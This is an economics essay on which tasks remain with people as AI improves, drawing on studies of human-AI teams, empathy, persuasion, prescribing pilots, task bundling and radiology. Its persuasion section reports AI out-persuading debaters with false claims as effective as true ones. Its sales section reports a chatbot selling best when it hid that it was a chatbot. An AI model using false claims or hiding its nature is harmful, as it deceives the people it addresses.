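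These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because chess seems to be a draw if both sides play well enough. Once every player has a nearly perfect engine, no partner can add much, human or not. Kasparov's lesson was probably right when he drew it, but it had stopped being true about ten years later. Edwards expects accountants, lawyers and doctors to face the same pressure within a decade. But everything a chess player needs to know is on the board, whereas a lawyer often knows things about a client that appear in no document. Chess is therefore a better guide to work in which the AI has all the information.

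### Where a person still adds something

A person can add value by making different mistakes from the AI's, as in the house-price example, but the benefit shrinks quickly as AI improves. If the AI's typical error falls from 1 to 0.5 while the person's stays at 2, the best weight on the person and the reduction in variance both fall from 20% to 6%. If the AI's error falls to 0.2, the reduction is about 1%, which is unlikely to justify a salary. The person's estimate also helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25 when the AI's error is 0.5, and below 0.1 when it is 0.2. A second AI could supply different mistakes more cheaply, as rival engines did for the chess teams, although models from different companies may be growing more alike.

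People may also be worth including if they prevent rare disasters, even if they lower average accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 20 small errors costing $100 each and one large error costing $100,000, for a total of $102,000. If a reviewer doubles the number of small errors but has a 50% chance of catching the large one, the expected total falls to $54,000. Vaccaro and colleagues make this argument for settings such as radiology and bail decisions. It assumes that people are good at catching errors they rarely see, but experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that they usually aren't.

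Splitting the task looks more promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned different parts to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better partner could be due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where the two divided the work, both against people alone and against the better partner. It presents this as a hypothesis because it tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also recommends dividing roles, but it proposes a framework without testing it.

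Suppose a job has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. The person gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The AI gets them right 70% and 95% of the time. Alone, the person succeeds in 54% of jobs and the AI in 67%. If the person does the first step and the AI the second, they succeed in 86%. This division avoids bad overrides because nobody has to decide case by case whom to trust. But if the AI improves from 70% to 92% on the first step, it succeeds in 87% of jobs alone, and keeping the person on that step lowers the success rate slightly. The arrangement works only while the person is better at some part of the task, and someone has to notice when that changes. An organisation that divided the work in 2024 could easily be using the wrong division by 2026.

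Of the advantages a person can bring, private information depends least on how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI predicts a shop's sales from past records, and the manager knows that the council will close the road outside the shop next week. Even a perfect analysis of the records would miss this, so the manager's information can improve the forecast however accurate the AI otherwise becomes. Participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study had the same kind of advantage, but they used it badly.

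It would be better for the manager to tell the AI about the road than to adjust its forecast herself, because the AI can probably estimate the effect of a closure more accurately. She would then contribute information more than judgment, and would be needed only until someone connected the AI to the council's notices. Employers can quite easily connect an AI to public records, emails and sales systems. It is harder to capture what a customer mentions in passing, or what a nurse notices while washing a patient, so people whose work gives them such information are likely to keep an advantage for longer.

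## Are skills in dealing with people safer than other skills?

Two of the five skills on Bussewitz's list, empathy and nurturing relationships, are skills in dealing with people. Economists reached a similar conclusion from labour-market data before chatbots existed.

### Why economists expected social skills to last

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming sorted American occupations by how much mathematics and social interaction they required. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of jobs that were above average in social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points. The share that were high in mathematics but low in social interaction, including many jobs in engineering and science, shrank by 3.3 points. Median hourly pay rose by about 26% in jobs that demanded both skills and by 5.9% in jobs that demanded mathematics alone.

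Deming also compared two generations of Americans when each was aged 25 to 33. In the earlier generation, people whose social skills were one standard deviation above average earned 2.0% more. In the later generation, which reached that age between 2004 and 2012, they earned 3.7% more. The gain from cognitive skills, as measured by a military entrance test, fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, but was still about four times as large as the gain from social skills. Deming measured social skills here only by how outgoing people said they were, which probably understates their value. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the increased gain from social skills went mostly to workers with a college education.

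Deming gave two reasons why computers had made social skills more valuable. The first was that computers were very poor at human interaction, because people read and react to one another without knowing the rules they follow. This is Polanyi's argument again, and it has been no better a guide to what computers can do in conversation than it was in driving.

His second reason concerns teamwork and doesn't depend on how well machines talk. Suppose Ann and Ben must each produce a report and a set of charts. Ann needs one hour for a report and three for charts, and Ben needs three for a report and one for charts. Each would take four hours alone. If Ann writes both reports and Ben makes all the charts, each works for two hours, plus the time they spend agreeing on what they want and clearing up misunderstandings. If that takes half an hour, each saves an hour and a half. If it takes two hours,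 they save nothing. In Deming's model, social skill reduces this coordination time.

AI can make skill in dealing with people less valuable even if it lacks that skill itself. Suppose Ann writes a report in an hour but is slow at making charts, and Ben is the reverse. If AI lets each of them do the slower task in an hour too, each can finish both tasks alone in two hours, and they have no reason to cooperate. But if AI encourages firms to take on projects that need many more people, coordination will matter more. Deming's data end in 2012, so we can't use them to judge which effect will be larger.

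### Are people more empathetic?

In studies that compare written replies to patients, raters usually find AI's replies more empathetic than those from doctors and nurses. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, and AI received significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the human professionals. Across the 13 studies with usable data, AI's lead was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Those 13 studies all tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now very old models.

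The best-known of these studies compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on an online forum. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote about 200. The study therefore compares AI with what busy doctors write, not with the kindest reply they could write. That is still the relevant comparison for a patient who would otherwise get the 50-word answer.

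Clinicians may also judge empathy differently from patients. In a 2024 study that the same review describes, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and doctors' answers 2.70.

AI also does well on tests of emotional understanding, which describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or how best to respond. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. These tests don't measure skills such as noticing that a silent colleague is upset.

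### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion allows a harder test than empathy ratings because researchers can measure whether the other person changes their mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat with a person or an AI. Participants weren't told which they were chatting with. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

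| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

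The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held its messages to about human length and speed, and it then did as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it produced 294 words almost instantly, while an elite debater's typical message was 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Most of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but they were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

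In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The donors also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

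These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation with a stranger, human or AI, doesn't seem to have much lasting effect on people.

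### What text leaves out

The empathy and persuasion studies used typed messages between strangers, so they leave out much of what dealing with people involves. The medium probably explains part of AI's lead in persuasion. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a person can listen. AI should therefore have a smaller lead in spoken persuasion, such as doorstep canvassing, than in typed debate. But even without its speed advantage, the AI tied with the best debaters.

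Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm in the Philippines to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. But these were structured interviews, so the result is not good evidence of how AI would handle a conversation with a bereaved relative.

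Touch is the clearest example of something text can't supply. In 2024 Julian Packheiser and colleagues pooled more than 130 studies of massage, stroking and other touch. Touch from robots or objects brought similar physical benefits to touch from people, but smaller benefits for mental health. This difference supports Iansiti's feeling about his nurse better than any study of written empathy could, although few of today's robots were designed to comfort people.

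Long relationships are harder to test. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people often persuade friends, patients or clients who already know and trust them, and that AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to such cases. Honesty also matters more in long relationships. In their experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and listeners hardly noticed the difference, but a customer who deals with the same adviser for ten years is much more likely to discover which claims were false.

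People can nonetheless form some kind of bond with a machine. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 106 of 210 adults with mental health problems used a therapy chatbot for four weeks. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among those with depression, and users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not a therapist, and four weeks is a short time for such a relationship.

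Dealing with a group is different again, because its members also have feelings about one another. In the closest test, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had small groups discuss divisive political questions and used an AI to draft statements that the whole group might accept. Group members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Mediation also involves work that the test did not cover, such as calming an angry meeting or persuading two rivals to share an office.

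### The "AI Skills Shift" paper

*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) appears to show that AI is weak at social skills. Jadhav and Danve tested four models on 263 written tasks covering 35 skills. The models scored 57.3 out of 100 on social skills and 62.1 on technical skills. Their lowest score was 42.2, for active listening. The paper concludes that language models are "measurably weak" at listening, reading, speaking, writing and social perception.

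The scoring can't support this conclusion. A program awarded points for features such as length, structure and words that suggest reasoning, with extra credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and working code in programming tasks. No person or model judged whether the answers were good. A good reply to someone whose father has just died might be two sentences long, and a program like this would mark it down for being short.

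Some of the results should also have raised doubts. The models scored lower on reading comprehension than on any technical skill, including equipment maintenance, although they read very well and cannot do physical work. They also scored 61.0 on hard tasks and 53.2 on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve attribute to longer answers earning more points. This 7.8-point distortion is larger than the 4.8-point gap between technical and social skills. No humans took the test for comparison, and the models were well behind the best available in April 2026.

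Jadhav and Danve acknowledge most of these problems in their limitations section and say that expert human ratings would suit social skills better. The studies of empathy and persuasion used human ratings or measured changes in opinion, and their results suggest the opposite of what Jadhav and Danve found.

### Wanting a human whatever the quality

In most of these comparisons, people didn't know whether they were reading an AI's words, and they react differently when they do know. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when told that a reply came from an AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, changed. People rated the replies labeled as human as more empathetic and supportive. The difference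 came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less from those that only showed understanding.

When Joshua Wenger and colleagues let people choose, most chose to receive empathy from a person rather than an AI, even though participants rated the AI's empathy more highly after reading it. This would make sense if people want someone to care about them, not just caring words.

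People's ratings of human and AI work don't measure how much they would give up to get the human version. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) tested this with a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of about 650 readers that AI wrote it and the rest that a published author did, then stopped the story halfway. Readers who thought AI had written it judged it more harshly, but they gave up just as much money and time to read the ending. Nearly 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. What people say about human-made work may therefore overstate how much extra they will pay for it.

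Evidence from sales calls points the other way. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company had either its staff or a voice chatbot phone more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople when it didn't reveal that it was a chatbot. When it revealed this at the start of the call, sales fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although its script was the same.

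Customers sometimes pay extra to avoid a human. The price-comparison company Obi checked nearly 90,000 fares in San Francisco in spring 2025. A ride in one of Waymo's driverless cars cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, and plenty of people still chose Waymo. They may have been paying for novelty, but many passengers also like having the car to themselves.

The pattern seems to depend on what the customer is buying. Someone who wants to get across town has little reason to care who drives. But someone who wants sympathy, or wants to watch a chess player under pressure, is buying something a machine can't provide by doing the task better. Many jobs fall between these cases. A patient may want a person to tell her that she has cancer but not mind if a machine reads the scan.

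It is less clear whether the preference fades with use. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, disclosing the use of AI did less damage among customers who had used AI before. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Both results suggest that reluctance shrinks with familiarity when people mainly want something done. But people who already like AI use it more, and none of these experiments followed the same people for years. The preference shows less sign of fading where people value human involvement for its own sake, as in chess.

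A preference for human work also protects workers only if buyers can tell who did it. Almost nobody could pick out the AI-generated tracks in Deezer's listening test, so musicians who want to benefit from this preference need trustworthy labels marking their recordings as human-made, or a live audience.

### When someone has to sign

Some tasks stay with people because the law requires a human to do them, and the question here is how long such requirements can last. The need for someone to be responsible is also one reason employers keep several tasks together in one job.

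Prescribing medicine is a good test. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that American laws limiting prescribing to licensed professionals go back more than 100 years. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily relax a rule for one AI product, under supervision, if the relevant regulator agrees (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In January 2026, Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions there. In October, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin, choosing from a fixed list based on photographs of the face and a questionnaire.

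ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the company plans to reduce the doctors' role:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a doctor checks every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

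For every 1,000 prescriptions, this means 2,000 reviews under the first stage's rules, 1,000 under the second's and about 100 under the third's, plus the problem cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same progression, but with one doctor in the first stage and more frequent reviews later. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. These requirements are modest, because even if none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

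Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, follows the same plan with stricter targets. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to review the first 250 requests in advance, with more than 98% agreement, and the next 1,000 afterwards, with more than 99% agreement, before monthly sampling begins. Texas and Wyoming have also waived rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

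Doctors objected to Doctronic's pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend it at once, because the state had not consulted the board and might have put patients at risk. The state went on to approve more pilots. This suggests that a profession's legal protection depends on its influence over the people who can waive it. A waiver can also be temporary, as with Nolla's one-year agreement, and it can't override federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the AI may count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

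Liability requires someone who can pay for the harm, not a person who looks at each case, so a company can be liable for what its AI does. This weakens the common argument that a human must stay involved because a machine can't be held liable. One clause of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Patients can then seek damages from the company, as they might from a hospital.

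A professional's signature can also still be required after most of the work behind it has gone. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This formally satisfied a law requiring a doctor's decision, but the law preserved very little medical work. Doctronic's co-founder expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients. Doctors would then keep their authority, but routine care would need far fewer of them.

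### Should some roles stay human on principle?

Another argument is that people should keep some work even if computers would do it better. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist, argued in 1976 that computers should not take over work that calls for respect, understanding and love, even if they could do it. Today people usually make this argument about judges, soldiers and doctors. On this view, a defendant facing prison deserves a decision from someone who understands what prison is and must answer publicly for the sentence. Wood and Rebera make this kind of argument when they claim that only people can bear moral responsibility.

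A related worry is that human control will disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to Utah's pilots partly because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Each reduction in oversight may look reasonable given the results so far, even if nobody would have agreed at the start to the final arrangement.

The main objection to reserving work for people is that the costs often fall on those who can't get a person. About one in three Americans live in a place with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and Nolla's chief executive argues that AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. He has a commercial interest, since he sells an acne service, but a patient who would otherwise wait months gains little from a rule that guarantees a human doctor only in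 theory. Having a human in the role doesn't guarantee respect or understanding either, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show. In Posner and Saran's experiments, human judges, not the AI, let a defendant's likeability affect the result.

A compromise is to give people the right to a human instead of requiring one in every case. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, and in many of the cases where it allows them, people can ask for a human to step in. Legion's AI must also pass patients to a clinician if they ask. Such a right serves people who want a human, but it will preserve jobs only to the extent that customers use it.

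The argument from principle for keeping people in a role is strongest for judges, jurors and elected officials, because being accountable to the public is part of the job's purpose. It is weak for products such as acne cream. As long as lawmakers accept the argument for a role, people will keep that role however capable AI becomes. But this protects whoever holds the licence or office, whether or not they are good with people.

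## Do the tasks left to people become more valuable?

Laws and customers' preferences may keep some tasks with people however good AI becomes. People keep most of their other tasks only because AI still does them worse, and these tasks tend to make up a shrinking part of each job. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that this could work out well because, if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that 10% becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do.

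### When one bad task spoils the rest

The best-known argument that these tasks become more valuable comes from Gans and his Toronto colleague Avi Goldfarb (2026). *O-Ring Automation* builds on an idea that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every step of a process has to go well, the quality of the result depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together, so an excellent sauce does not make up for raw chicken.

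Gans and Goldfarb apply this to one worker's job. She divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks and does each one better the more time she gives it. A machine can take over any task at a fixed quality. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. Write n for the number of tasks, k for the number that machines do, θ for the machines' quality and h for the worker's hours. If the quality of her work equals the time she spends on it, output is

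Y = θ^k × (h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has one hour for a job with four tasks. The quality of each task equals the fraction of an hour she spends on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. If she spends a quarter of an hour on each, output is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1/256, which we can value at $100. Machines then take over two of the tasks and do them exactly as well as she did. She now has half an hour for each of the other two, so their quality doubles. Output rises to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/64, which is four times as much and worth $400. The whole gain comes from her extra attention to the remaining tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Output would rise even if the machines were worse than she was, as long as they did their two tasks more than half as well.

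While machines can't do the last two tasks, nothing gets made without her, and competition between firms to hire her would push her pay towards $400, less the rent on the machines. Now suppose that machines become able to do those two tasks at 0.5, the quality she has just reached. The firm can then make $400 without her, and if she kept to those tasks, she would be worth only the rent she saved it. But if she spends the whole hour on one of the first two tasks, which machines still do at 0.25, its quality rises to 1 and output rises to $1,600, so she still adds $1,200. She is worth no more than the rent only once machines do every task as well as she could in a full hour.

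Machines are more likely to improve gradually and at all four tasks. The next table shows the most a firm can produce with and without her as the machines improve. It excludes rent and assumes that the price of the product doesn't fall.

| Machines' quality at every task | Best output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $400 | $100 | $300 |
| 0.50 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
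| 0.75 | $10,800 | $8,100 | $2,700 |
| 0.90 | $18,700 | $16,800 | $1,900 |
| 1.00 | $25,600 | $25,600 | $0 |

From the second row on, she does best by spending the whole hour on one task. What she adds grows ninefold, then falls to zero when the machines match her best work. A reader who commented on Imas's essay warned that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

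Firms may also adopt the machines suddenly. In the row where machines have a quality of 0.75, automating one task raises output from $100 to about $710, and automating three raises it to $10,800. If machines cost $1,000 for each task, automating one task loses money, but automating three costs $3,000 and is profitable. A firm that tries one tool at a time could decide AI isn't worth having shortly before a competitor automates most of the job.

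Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up a job's tasks as though they were independent. But this result holds only if freed time improves the remaining work, and sometimes it doesn't. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, present an experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. People with ChatGPT finished 40% faster and got better grades. But most submitted its text with little or no editing, and those who worked on it for longer did not get higher grades. Participants may have wanted to finish quickly, so the experiment doesn't refute the focus mechanism, but it shows that we can't assume it.

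Imas adds two more conditions. Customers have to respond strongly to lower prices, as with any automation, and the job has to include many tasks. A firm that spends $10 million automating one task out of 20 still has to pay someone to do the other 19, whereas spending the same amount on the only remaining task saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is nearly all driving, than about management consultants, even though the consultants have higher exposure scores.

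### Why some jobs come apart

The O-ring model assumes that one person does all the tasks that machines don't. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models the cost of dividing a job. In the model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a person who does both, or it can do one alone and leave the other to a person. In a weak bundle, where dividing the job is cheap, AI takes over one task, and workers lose out if demand doesn't rise much when the price falls. In a strong bundle, where dividing it is expensive, AI makes the worker better at the job, and she still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

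In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why tasks stay bundled together. First, a firm often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a software bug may reveal a much more awkward problem with the account. Wu visited a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still relied on people, partly because, a manager told him, constant switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. Second, doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. *Workflows and Automation* uses this to explain why automating the first few tasks in a group may add almost nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Third, when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, nobody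 can easily tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for all of it.

Travel agents' tasks formed a weak bundle, because customers could easily search for flights and book hotels without them. American travel agencies now employ over 60% fewer people than at the peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved to expensive, complicated trips and charged for planning them. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The work left to people, Amodei's 10%, became better paid relative to other jobs, but it employed fewer than half as many of them.

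Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports a finding by Garicano and colleagues that the remaining work can also lose value, because workers whom AI frees from one task crowd into what is left and the extra supply lowers its price. Garicano's favourite example of a strong bundle is the bank manager who looks after small businesses, because her research into a client's finances feeds directly into the meeting. But suppose a bank found a way to separate the two tasks. It has 100 managers, who each spend half the week on research and the other half holding 10 meetings. If AI does the research, they have time for 2,000 meetings a week in total. If clients want only 1,200, the bank needs just 60 managers, and the other 40 can compete for the work only by accepting less pay.

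Gans and Goldfarb reach a more optimistic result because their worker uses the time she saves to do the same work better, while these managers use theirs to do more of it. Customers will want better work in some jobs and more of it in others. A client facing bankruptcy may pay for a better meeting, but most clients renewing an overdraft probably don't need one.

Firms also have a reason to break up strong bundles. According to Owens, the three economists find that productivity rises most when firms take jobs apart, although this can also lower wages. Garicano went further in a July 2026 talk, saying that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation, according to the summary on Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

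Garicano's costs of separation also depend partly on what AI can't yet do. Handovers are a drawback only while AI needs a person for the delicate part of a call. If AI could both read the scan and talk to the patient, the benefit of having one mind do both would be a reason to give AI both tasks. In the talk, Garicano argued that bundling raises the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can work alone. A higher threshold delays replacement but doesn't rule it out. He thinks the safest work is deciding between people with conflicting interests, because they accept a decision more readily from someone they can sue or fire. He grants that AI could acquire that standing in principle, but points out that the courts, registries and licences behind it took centuries to build for people.

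### Whether AI takes the expert part or the simple part

Pay also depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Autor and Thompson found this by comparing accounting clerks, who lost the simple part of their job, with inventory clerks, who lost the expert part. Autor's example of a job that lost its expert part is driving passengers. With ride-hailing, drivers no longer need to know a city's streets, so many more people can do the job.

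Work that is routine for one occupation may be the most expert part of another. Bookkeeping is the simple part of an accountant's job, but it may be the hardest thing an office assistant does.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how employers divide tasks into jobs. He assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who gives simple tasks to an expert pays expert wages for them. If she gives them to someone else, that person has to work out what has already happened. Employers weigh the extra wages against this extra work.

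Suppose a law partner costs $300 an hour, a junior costs $50, and reviewing the documents in a case takes ten hours. The partner could do the review herself for $3,000, or give it to the junior for $500 and spend an hour catching up on what he found, for a total of $800. If AI cuts the review to one hour for either of them, the junior can do it for $50, but the partner must still spend an hour catching up, which brings the total to $350. Doing it herself costs $300, so the partner's job grows slightly and the junior's disappears.

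In Gans's model, the bundle of tasks that protects a top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to supply the automated task. This result depends on how people use the AI. If the AI's reports came in a standard form that anyone could act on without knowing the case, the partner would not need to catch up on it, and the $50 junior would be the cheaper choice. In the model, machines with such standard interfaces split jobs, while machines that require the user to know the context can widen them.

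A partner who protects her own position this way may still leave her firm with nobody to replace her. In his slides, Autor asks whether people can acquire judgment without the routine work they used to learn it from, and he leaves the question open.

Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, by Freund and Mann, presents a model in which automating a task makes the remaining ones more important, so the effect on a worker's pay depends on all her skills. If AI writes a consultancy's reports, a consultant hired for her prose would earn less, while a colleague who writes badly but handles clients well would earn more.

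### Ten years of radiologists

Radiology is the most famous test of these ideas. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

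Radiologists are in short supply ten years after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. A job site for radiologists listed 7,469 vacancies in May 2026. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 10%.

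A radiologist who mainly reads scans may well spend most of her working time on the task that Hinton said AI would take. People who cite radiology as proof that bundles of tasks protect jobs usually say that reading scans is only part of the work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. But a reader of the Works in Progress article noticed that the other 64% includes meals, teaching, and procedures that only some radiologists perform, while talking to colleagues took less than 18%.

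It is doubtful that AI has taken over radiologists' central task, reading scans. Works in Progress reports that a tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and that most tools look for a single condition in one type of image. Only about half of radiologists used AI in 2024. If these limits explain why the job has survived, radiology does not yet show what happens to a job when AI takes over its central task. However, Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI and suspected that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks was incomplete. Both descriptions could be accurate, since AI can outperform radiologists in a laboratory comparison and still fail on a hospital's blurred or unusual scans.

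Rules and insurance would have protected the job in either case. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and that many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone.

Demand was also rising because the population is ageing and scans have become quicker and easier to order. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became about twice as productive at reading CT scans within a year. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result, and that Americans with insurance had 60% more scans per person in 2008 than in 2000. This is the best evidence in the case that higher productivity can raise demand for the people who remain, though the technology was not AI.

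Meanwhile the supply of radiologists grew slowly, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans between 2010 and 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Hinton's forecast may have contributed to the shortage. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* says that students came to see radiology as a risky career, and that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the training places in 2020.

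Rising demand and slow training would have raised radiologists' pay without any AI, so the case is weak evidence for the focus mechanism, though it does refute Hinton's timetable. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that the profession is too unusual to be a guide to others. That seems right at least about the rules, since no public insurer requires a person to do work such as writing a firm's marketing copy.

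A better test may be starting in breast screening. In September 2026, the company Vara received European certification for AI that reports normal breast scans without a radiologist in 32 countries (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). In the United States, the breast radiologist Wendie Berg expects autonomous AI, together with a shift to paying by volume of work, to bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" (Diagnostic Imaging, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026). Most screening scans are normal, so radiologists would lose many quick cases and keep the difficult ones. On Autor and Thompson's account, this should make the job more expert and better paid. But pay could fall if the radiologists who used to read the normal scans all compete for the difficult ones.

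### When no bottleneck is left

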